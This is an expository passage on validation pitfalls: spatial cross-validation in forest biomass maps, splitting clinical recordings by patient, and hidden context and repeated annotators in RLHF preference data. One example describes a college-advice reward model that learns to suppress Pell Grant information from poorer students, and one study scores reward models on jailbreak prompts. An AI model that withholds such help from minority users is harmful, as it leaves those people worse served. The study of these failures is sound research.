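Confounding biases an estimate in a particular direction however many places the survey covers, whereas a false association from autocorrelation is as likely to be positive as negative and shrinks towards zero as the number of clusters grows. But a region has a limited number of separate climates and soils, so there may be no more clusters to survey. A flexible learner with dozens of smooth inputs also has many chances to find one that follows biomass by chance.

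### The central African inventory

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although both were made with models reported to be highly accurate. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) investigated how this could happen by imitating the standard mapping procedure with unusually good field data.

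The data came from inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries. Crews measured and identified about 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. The researchers averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares and removed squares with too few plots, gaps in the tree cover or signs of recent clearing or fire. The remaining 28,225 squares were the training data.

The model was a random forest with 36 inputs. Nine were ten-year averages of how the vegetation reflects light, measured by MODIS, an imaging instrument on NASA satellites. The other 27 described climate, terrain and soil. MODIS becomes insensitive to further biomass above about 100 tonnes per hectare, and these forests averaged 296, which gave reason to doubt that the satellite data would help.

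The researchers first used ordinary cross-validation, splitting the squares at random into ten parts. They then grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across, and held out one cluster at a time.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

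R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass. The definition used in the Fragile Families Challenge, which compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the training average, would give about 0.11 for the held-out clusters.

The random split gave a good result because biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres and almost every test square had training squares close by. To measure the effect, Ploton and colleagues tested one square at a time and removed all training squares within a chosen radius of it. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed and about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres. Beyond 100 kilometres it was practically zero, and the model's error was no lower than that from predicting the training average for every square.

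Removing nearby squares could also have removed every training example of the local climate, making the test unfair. The researchers therefore tested only on squares whose conditions still fell within the range of the remaining training data.

### Recognising a place from its climate

A model can predict biomass well near the plots without learning what determines it. Suppose one district has high biomass because swamps kept loggers out, and its combination of rainfall, temperature and elevation occurs nowhere else in the survey. A decision tree can isolate the district with a few splits on these inputs, then predict the average biomass of the training squares there. That prediction works well for another square in the district, but would be far too high for a forest outside the survey that has the same climate and elevation and is easy for loggers to reach.

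In this example, logging is an omitted variable, and the climate inputs act as a proxy for it because the model can infer a plot's location from them. Much the same can happen with any unrecorded cause of biomass that varies smoothly across space.

Two experiments suggest that the central African model worked largely in this way. In the first, Ploton and colleagues trained a random forest using only each square's geographical coordinates. It did about as well as the model with 36 inputs, and its accuracy fell with distance in the same way. In the second, they used the satellite and environmental inputs to predict the coordinates. The typical error was about 25 kilometres, well within the distance over which biomass is correlated.

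Checking the model's errors for a spatial pattern, a common diagnostic, would have missed the problem. Such a pattern could indicate that a model lacks an important variable. After the random split, the random forest's errors showed no spatial pattern because its predictions already reproduced it.

Climate may still affect biomass despite the low score on distant squares. The effect may differ between regions, or the random forest may have fitted local detail at the expense of a weaker relationship that holds everywhere. Linear models showed less obvious overfitting on the same data. The researchers acknowledge that other satellite variables, such as those that track seasonal changes in vegetation, might also work better. Still, a model that had learned a strong and general relationship would have predicted biomass better than coordinates alone.

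The two disputed maps may or may not have the same weakness. Their training data came from a satellite laser that took readings every 170 metres along tracks tens of kilometres apart, so a random split would have put close neighbours in both the training and test sets. The makers of the maps had not released the data, so Ploton and colleagues could not check. Ploton and colleagues claim only that simple interpolation between the laser readings would probably have been as good, not that the maps are wrong.

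Reanalyses of global maps have found similar drops. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite results from Ludwig and colleagues (2023). R² fell from 0.46 with a random split to 0.19 with a spatial one for a map of soil nematodes (tiny worms), and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a map of specific leaf area (a leaf's area relative to its mass).

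The researchers who made the nematode map reported an R² of 0.86 from a random split, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 with coordinates alone. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because their random-split scores, 0.86 and 0.46, are too far apart. But both reanalyses cast doubt on using the map as evidence of what nematodes need.

### The objection to spatial cross-validation

Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy". As Linnenbrink and colleagues recount the argument, holding out whole regions forces the model to predict far from its training data, even if most of the map lies close to a plot. The test is then harder than the real task and exaggerates the error. Wadoux and colleagues showed this with simulated Amazon biomass, where they knew the correct value everywhere. With plots spread randomly over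 the area, spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated the map's error.

Suppose, using the central African results, that half of a map is as close to a plot as the squares in the random split, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes, and the other half is more than 100 kilometres from any plot, with a typical error of 82 tonnes. The typical error for the whole map is √((56.5² + 82²)/2), or about 70 tonnes. A random split would underestimate it at 56.5 tonnes, and a test that kept all training data 100 kilometres away would overestimate it at 82.

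Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. The map's makers choose test sites at random from the whole area, so that every site has a known chance of selection, and send crews to measure them. The average error at those sites, weighted if some had a higher chance of selection, is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error. Autocorrelation does not bias it, because the randomness comes from the choice of sites, not from any assumption about the forest. Linnenbrink and colleagues agree that this is the best test. It is expensive because many sites would be days from the nearest road, and most maps rely on existing measurements.

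If a probability sample is unavailable, Wadoux and colleagues consider random cross-validation a possible alternative and would avoid spatial cross-validation altogether. Their advice against spatial cross-validation is hard to accept for data like the logging inventories. Their own simulation showed that random cross-validation considerably overestimates accuracy when the plots are clustered, as Ploton and colleagues had also found.

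The objection is a strong one about accuracy, but it has little bearing on what the model has learned. A map made from coordinates alone could be highly accurate, and a probability sample would correctly measure that accuracy. To find out whether the model has learned a relationship between climate and biomass, researchers need tests in which identifying the location does not help. Linnenbrink and colleagues likewise suggest that models built for explanation probably need tests that force extrapolation.

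### Matching the test to the map

Some recent methods are designed to make the test as difficult as the real task, rather than requiring a choice between random and spatial splits. One of them, nearest-neighbour distance matching, first measures the distance from every location on the map to its nearest training plot. It then divides the plots into folds so that the distances from held-out plots to their nearest training plots have a similar distribution. The result is close to a random split if the plots cover the map evenly, and resembles a spatial split if they sit in a few clusters.

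Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this by extending the Amazon simulation to four layouts of plots: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one being mapped. They repeated each simulation 100 times and compared the estimated error with the true error.

Random cross-validation worked for the random layout but was too optimistic when the plots were clustered. Holding out spatial blocks was too pessimistic for the random layout. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for all the layouts except the one where the map covered a new region, for which every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. Rearranging the existing plots cannot show how a model will perform in conditions that none of them represent. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy only for locations whose inputs are about as close to the training data as those in the cross-validation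 were.

Distance is not the only thing that makes a location hard to predict. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, propose target-weighted cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Test the model on one observation at a time, removing training data within a radius that varies from test to test.
2. Record the distance to the nearest remaining training point and the environmental conditions at the test location.
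3. Give each test a weight, so that the weighted mix of distances and conditions matches the mix across the whole map.
4. Average the squared errors using these weights.

In their simulation, 200 observations came from a square area where the outcome was noisier towards one side. The observations were spread at random, gathered in ten clusters, or concentrated towards one end. Target weighting was nearly unbiased in all three cases, as was a related method that estimates the weights with a statistical model. Distance matching removed the bias for the clustered sample but not for the one concentrated at one end, because it can reproduce the right distances and still test on the wrong mix of low-noise and high-noise locations. This probably explains why distance matching looked better in the Amazon simulation, where the researchers varied the geographical layout of the plots.

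Brenning and Suesse also mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany from 503 monitoring stations. Half of the stations were in the most densely populated 2 percent of the country, where pollution varies more from place to place. Both random and spatial cross-validation therefore tested the model mostly in places where pollution is hard to predict. The weighted estimates of the typical error were 15 to 35 percent lower than the unweighted ones.

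Nobody knows the true error of the German map, so this result does not confirm the weighted estimates. These estimates also depend heavily on a few rural stations. The weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was 63.

It is common to report both scores as limits on the true accuracy, but if the weighted estimates for Germany are right, the true error there was lower than both scores indicated. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image–label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal, 2026) reports both scores in this way for five neural networks that label land use in satellite images. Holding out consecutive runs of images, instead of splitting the images at random, lowered the score by up to 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was more than the difference between the networks. Publishing both scores is still better than publishing only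 the higher one.

Some forest-mapping researchers now treat spatial splits as standard. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, call random splits inappropriate for spatial data. Their neural network takes nearby laser measurements of biomass as an input, so it uses proximity explicitly instead of inferring location from other variables. It also learns to assign higher uncertainty where those measurements are sparse or contradictory.

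For testing, they hold out 0.1-degree square tiles and exclude the adjacent tiles from training, which leaves a gap of about 11 kilometres near the equator. They consider this enough for typical forests, but it is much less than the 120 kilometres over which biomass was correlated in central Africa. A test with this gap may be adequate for a map that fills in spaces between laser tracks, but it would not show how the model performs in a region without measurements.

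Even a carefully chosen split may be only a rough guide to performance in another period. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev trained models on data from 2003 to 2018 to predict where a small flowering plant grows in Norway and Sweden. They then compared the results of several kinds of cross-validation with results on data from earlier years. The two best kinds split the data into blocks about as wide as the range of autocorrelation or into groups of locations with similar environments, but their correlations with the results for the earlier years were only about 0.5.

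### Repeated recordings of the same patients

Medical datasets often contain many recordings of each person, which can cause the same problem as neighbouring plots. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give a small invented example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person's speed never changes, and the dataset has ten recordings of each person.

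If a random split puts some recordings from every person in the training data, a model can diagnose the rest perfectly by matching walking speeds, for example by learning that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. If the test uses only people who are absent from the training data, the model cannot classify the slow healthy person or the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50 percent.

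They found a large gap in real data too. A public dataset contained 10,299 smartphone recordings of 30 people walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. A random forest trained to identify the activity had an error of about 2 percent with a split by recording, whether the data covered two people or all 30. With a split by person, the error was 27 percent when the data covered two people and about 7 percent when the model trained on 29 people and predicted the thirtieth. Adding people improved the model considerably, but the split by recording did not reveal this.

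The researchers then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 split the data by recording for testing. Among papers that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6 percent with a split by recording and 13.0 percent with a split by person. The papers studied different conditions, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

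Max Little, a reviewer of the paper, disagreed with its advice in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), which prints comments by two reviewers and the original researchers' reply. Little argued that recordings can cluster by person and still be independent. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, successive recordings of the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06. But the distribution of recordings differed from person to person. Holding out a person therefore makes the test data differ from the training data, which violates an assumption of cross-validation and can make a model look worse than it is.

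The disagreement depends on where future recordings will come from. Little's model fits and a random split is reasonable if they come from people already in the dataset, but a random split is not reasonable if they come from new patients. Two recordings of a new patient both depend on who that patient is, so they are correlated in the sense of ρ in the formula for effective sample size. They can still be independent once we know the patient, and a low correlation between successive recordings indicates only this second kind of independence.

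Saeb and colleagues answered that if the study recruited its participants at random, a held-out participant is no different from a future patient, who will also differ from everyone in the training data. Their simulation supports this. When they tested the trained models on ten new simulated people, the error was close to the estimate from splitting the data by person and much higher than the estimate from splitting it by recording.

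Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, also thought that the intended use should determine how the data are split into training and test sets. A tool that tracks a known patient should be trained on earlier recordings and tested on later ones. If the tool will diagnose new patients, it needs to be tested on people absent from the training data, preferably with more than one person in each test set, because an error rate from a single person is very unreliable.

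In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) reanalysed voice recordings from the study that supplied Little's example. They predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients. A regularised linear regression had an R² of 0.105 with a split by recording and −0.037 with a split by person. Its predictions for new patients were no better than the average of the training data. A random forest, which is more flexible, did much worse on the split by person, with an R² of −0.483, so a lack of flexibility was not the problem.

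Many recordings per patient do not make up for having only 42 patients. If severity scores from the same patient had a correlation of 0.9, the 5,875 recordings would carry about as much information as 47 independent ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) simulated 30 people with 20 recordings each. Accuracy was 97 percent when the test split the recordings at random and 71 percent when it held out one person at a time.

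Little's other objection has held up better. If the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age instead of disease, and a split by person will not reveal the mistake because the training and test sets both contain the age difference. Little's example was hypothetical, but Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026) reported a real one in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*.

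The database contains overnight recordings of brain, heart and muscle activity. The researchers rebuilt four published classifiers and used recordings from 94 people, who were either healthy or had one of four sleep disorders. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers averaged over the five groups. Guessing would score 0.20. For the last column, the researchers also adjusted the signals for differences between recording equipment.

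| Rebuilt classifier | Random split of segments | Patients held out | Patients held out, one diagnosis each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, brain signals | 0.811 | 0.177 | 0.331 |
| Decision trees, brain signals | 0.680 | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| Neural network, three kinds of signal | 0.983 | 0.415 | 0.414 |
| Neural network, heart signals | 0.991 | 0.390 | 0.447 |

One network scored below chance on new patients, which Ifat and colleagues traced to the way its code balanced the five groups. A simpler logistic regression on summaries of each person's night scored 0.572 on new patients. A model using only age scored 0.504, and adding age to the logistic regression did not improve its score. The median age was 31 among healthy people and 72 among those with REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people lose the normal muscle paralysis of dreaming sleep.

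The equipment also differed. Nine of the 15 healthy people were recorded on something other than the main system, compared with two of the 79 patients. Among the healthy people, features of the recordings identified the system perfectly before the researchers adjusted the signals, and with an AUC of 0.852 afterwards. The score of 0.572 may be a fair estimate for new patients from the same clinic with the same mix of ages and machines. To find out how much of it reflects the disorders, researchers would need to record healthy volunteers in their sixties and seventies on the same system as the patients.

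## Human preference labels for language models: unrecorded context and repeated annotators

It is hard to write down what makes a good chatbot answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers of language models therefore collect many of these choices to use as training data. The records usually contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not who chose or what that person wanted from the answer. These missing details are omitted variables, and if a few annotators make many of the choices, the records also depend on one another.

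### From choices to a reward model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score, its reward.
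3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

The usual formula for the second step is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being the choice. If A's reward is 1 higher, its chance is 73 percent, and if it is 3 higher, 95 percent. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of values, which is reasonable if people disagree mainly through carelessness or because the two responses are almost equally good.

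### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give such information a low score. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

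They prove that when every pair of responses is compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates must add up to its actual ones. If the predicted total were too low, raising that response's reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate against any rival, so the rewards put the responses in the same order as their average win rates.

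This order can differ from the order of average benefit. In the invented example below, 60 percent of annotators value three responses one way and 40 percent value them another way, and every annotator always picks the response they value more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of annotators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
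| Wins against A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Wins against B | 60% | – | 0% |
| Wins against C | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A wins a majority against each rival and has by far the highest average value, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. With C's reward set to 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. It predicts that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do. No three rewards can reproduce all three win rates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases training converges to the closest fit the model allows, with more weight on the pairs that annotators compared more often.

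More labels of the same kind would only make the estimates of 60, 60 and 100 percent more precise, and B would still rank first. A larger network would not help either, because the calculation already lets each response have any reward.

However, changing the mix of comparisons can change the ranking. If A and B are equally common among the sampled responses and C makes up less than a fifth of them, A comes first. The frequency of C therefore determines whether A or B wins, even though nobody ranks C first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025) estimated how much different political groups valued each answer to 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136 of those.

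Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted ranking then orders responses by how many of these votes each one wins, which would put A first.

### What choices leave undetermined

In this example, majority voting finds the response with the highest average value only by luck. If the 60 percent valued A at 1.5 instead of 10, they would still prefer A to B and B to C. Every choice would be the same, but A's average value would be 0.9, below B's 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from unlimited anonymous comparisons, so average value is not identified.

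Inconsistent choices reveal a little more about how strongly people prefer one option, because people waver less when they care more, but anonymous data still do not show which option has the higher average value. Suppose 70 percent of people value A 1 point more than B and the other 30 percent value it 10 points less. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 51 percent of comparisons, although its average value is 2.3 points lower. A would also win 51 percent if everyone valued it about 0.05 points more than B. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility proof to any continuous model of how people choose.

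Average value is not obviously the right target, though. It requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and it lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The Borda count favours compromises, and a developer could reasonably choose B on purpose because nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of the annotators rank A last. The numbers in my example make A look clearly better, but a developer who has only the annotators' choices cannot see those numbers.

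The two rankings also agree in some cases, for example when hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to the value of every response. Ordinary carelessness might add noise of this kind, but a lasting disagreement about particular kinds of response would not.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the formula for a choice becomes

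P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that people would judge the response differently depending on something the data leave out.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers combined the halves without giving the model information about which half each comparison came from. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

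| Reward model and training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both, cautious ranking | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, both, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking uses the 1st percentile of each response's scores instead of the mean, so it penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. With the mean, the two new models scored the harmful response higher in 30.5 and 32.1 percent of cases, more often than the standard model did. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking, which the learned ranges made possible. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

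The ranges also served as a warning sign. For the first version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels and 53% with both. But these figures depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Shirali and colleagues later proved that no method in a class covering most practical estimation methods can consistently estimate, from anonymous choices, how much people differ in the strength of their preferences.

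Some newer work uses datasets with several people's labels for each comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets to train models that output a mean and a standard deviation. These labels show whether people split 6 to 4 or all agreed, but not how much each person cared.

### Recording who chose, and why

Even a second label from each person can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose A and B each win half of their comparisons. Everyone could be indifferent, or half of the people could strongly prefer A and the other half B. If each person answers the question twice, the two answers match half of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution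 of preferences. They add that response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

Shirali and colleagues studied what a developer could do with labels from every type of user. Suppose there are three types, each choosing independently according to the Bradley-Terry formula. For each type, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the difference in value that type places on them. Multiplying the three odds gives the odds that all three choose A rather than all three choosing B, which equal e raised to the sum of the differences. The developer can therefore estimate the average difference, which is a third of that sum, from unanimous comparisons.

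To test this, the researchers relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average value in 89.6 percent of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9 percent. For language models trained directly on the choices, without a reward model, using unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The method wastes data because it ignores every comparison on which the types disagree. The researchers prove that, with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that converges to the right answer must ignore these comparisons.

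These methods depend on people choosing more consistently when they care more. Each annotator in the A, B and C example always makes the same choice between the same two options, so even if we recorded who made each choice, we could not tell whether the 60 percent valued A at 10 or at 1.5.

When people write their own prompts, their purpose can also affect both which responses they see and which one they choose. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Expertise is then a confounder, and a model trained on these records may wrongly predict that anyone who asks a technical question wants jargon.

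They tested this on a version of HH-RLHF with added labels for what an annotator with the other purpose would have chosen. The reward models received the annotator's purpose as an input, so it was not an omitted variable. When everyone who cared about helpfulness saw one kind of prompt and everyone who cared about harmlessness saw the other, the models predicted choices well for those combinations. Accuracy on the opposite combinations was just under 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The training data had no overlap between purposes and kinds of prompt, so the models could only extrapolate.

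Accuracy on the opposite combinations rose as the researchers mixed more of them into the training data. It rose further when they gave the model a separate final layer for each purpose and penalised its shared layers for encoding the kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar still think better data collection matters more than better architectures. They recommend assigning prompts at random, asking people for their reasons, and using information about users to infer what they want.

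### Repeated annotators

If the 60 and 40 percent groups are the whole population but only ten annotators supply the labels, there is a 17 percent chance that at least six of the ten come from the smaller group. The data would then show a majority for B over A, even if each annotator supplied many labels.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error in the whole population. For m annotators with n labels each, the bound depends mainly on the square root of

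(1/m) × (variation within annotators / n + variation between annotators)

As with clusters of forest plots, the bound levels off as the number of labels n grows but goes to zero as the number of annotators m grows. If labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 labels from ten people have an effective sample size of about 50.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a different person. But linking labels from the same person reveals how preferences differ, and this design makes that impossible. A sensible compromise would be to have many annotators give at least a few labels each.

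Natural-language researchers knew of a similar problem before reward models became common. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which paid workers wrote the examples as well as the answers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, a single worker wrote 24 percent of the science questions. Giving the language model BERT the writer's ID raised its accuracy on this dataset from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone.

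When the researchers tested on questions by workers not represented in the training data, accuracy on OpenBookQA was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. To check whether some workers had written harder questions, they moved a small part of a worker's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so writing habits missing from the training data had caused much of the drop. The effect was much smaller in the third dataset, MNLI, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

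Annotators who only rate texts leave no writing style in the data, but they still have rating habits. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, including ratings of how polite an email was and how offensive a comment was. For people in the training data, giving the model an identification number for each person improved predictions much more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. For new people, neither the number nor the demographic details improved predictions over using the text alone.

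An identification number cannot help with someone the model has never seen, so the result for demographics is more informative. The researchers found that demographic details had helped mainly when an annotator's combination of them was unique and so worked like an identification number. The model had learned how particular people rated, but very little about how groups such as older people rate in general.

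*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models that predict each annotator's ratings separately were less accurate for people who disagreed more with the other annotators. Having more labels from a person did not significantly improve accuracy. If the same pattern holds for preference data, personalised models will work worst for the people whose preferences a single shared reward model already predicts poorly.

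A few choices from a new person may be more useful than their demographics. Barreto and colleagues learn a set of general features from many people's choices, then keep them fixed and estimate only how much weight a new user gives each one. In their experiments, this method's advantage over a single shared reward model grew with the number of annotators and with how much they disagreed. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a similar design, while *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's values from a few example choices.

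### Omitted variables when the input is text

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways a language model can lack relevant information. Some facts, such as who wrote or labelled the text, are not in it. Others are in the text, where a human reader could find them, but are lost when the model converts the text into a list of numbers.

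Both matter when a developer has labelled texts from one source and wants to know how well a model will do on another. The usual approach gives more weight to the labelled texts that resemble those from the new source. This corrects only for differences that the numerical representation captures. Lin and colleagues add a penalty for the rest, which gives a worst-case error:

worst-case error = adjusted estimate of the error + penalty for omitted variables

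The penalty has the same form as the sensitivity bound in the Windows study, except that the comparison is between two sources of text instead of treated and untreated groups. The user must again assume values for the three terms that describe the missing variables (ρ, C_Y and C_D). Their product is the assumed strength in the results below.

The first experiment used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and the MATH set of competition problems. The new sources were two altered versions of MATH, one that changed only surface details such as the numbers and one that changed the logic of the solution. The usual adjustment underestimated the error on both, and more so on the harder version. The researchers then estimated how much was missing by raising the assumed strength until the worst-case error matched the actual error.

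They also trained simple models to minimise the worst-case error instead of the adjusted estimate. In a partly simulated test with Amazon reviews, they knew the true strengths because they had hidden some of the variables themselves. The new method's advantage grew as the hidden variables became more important.

For two real datasets, they tried 11 assumed strengths, where zero gives the usual adjustment. In EmoBank, people rated how positive a sentence sounded, and the two sources differed in how positive the writer had meant to be. Performance on the new source was best at an assumed strength of about 0.8. The hate speech data used Reddit comments as the first source and comments from the social network Gab as the second. Performance there was best at about 0.06. Performance declined above these values because the models were trained to handle differences larger than the real ones.

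A developer without labels from the new source could not find these peaks, and a value borrowed from one dataset could be more than ten times too high or too low for another. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible value by measuring how much a richer representation of the text adds to a simpler one. Because both representations come from the same words, this is a reasonable guide to information lost from the text but a much weaker guide to facts outside it.

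### Whether larger models recover the context

Some of the missing context may be recoverable, because a long conversation often reveals what the user wants and a larger model may keep details that a smaller one loses. In the MATH experiment, Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with representations from word lists, older language models such as BERT, and GPT-4.1. On the problems with changed logic, GPT-4.1 had the lowest upper estimate of what was missing, while most of the others barely distinguished the altered problems from the originals. This is some evidence that better representations help, but it doesn't show how much size alone contributes, because GPT-4.1 differs from the others in much more than size.

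All the models had similar estimates on the problems with only surface changes. The researchers suggest that what remained there may come from factors outside the text, which a better representation would not capture. The EmoBank and hate-speech models used simple word-based representations, so a modern language model might well infer more of a writer's intent.

A larger model could learn to recognise medical experts from the wording of their questions, much as BERT recognised the writers of science questions. That would improve predictions for typical users, but the model could wrongly predict that a patient who copies a question from a specialist's letter wants a technical answer rather than a plain one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar produced this kind of failure even though their models had the user's purpose as an input. A sentence from the patient asking for plain language would add the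 missing information, provided the training data include enough people who ask technical questions and want simple answers.
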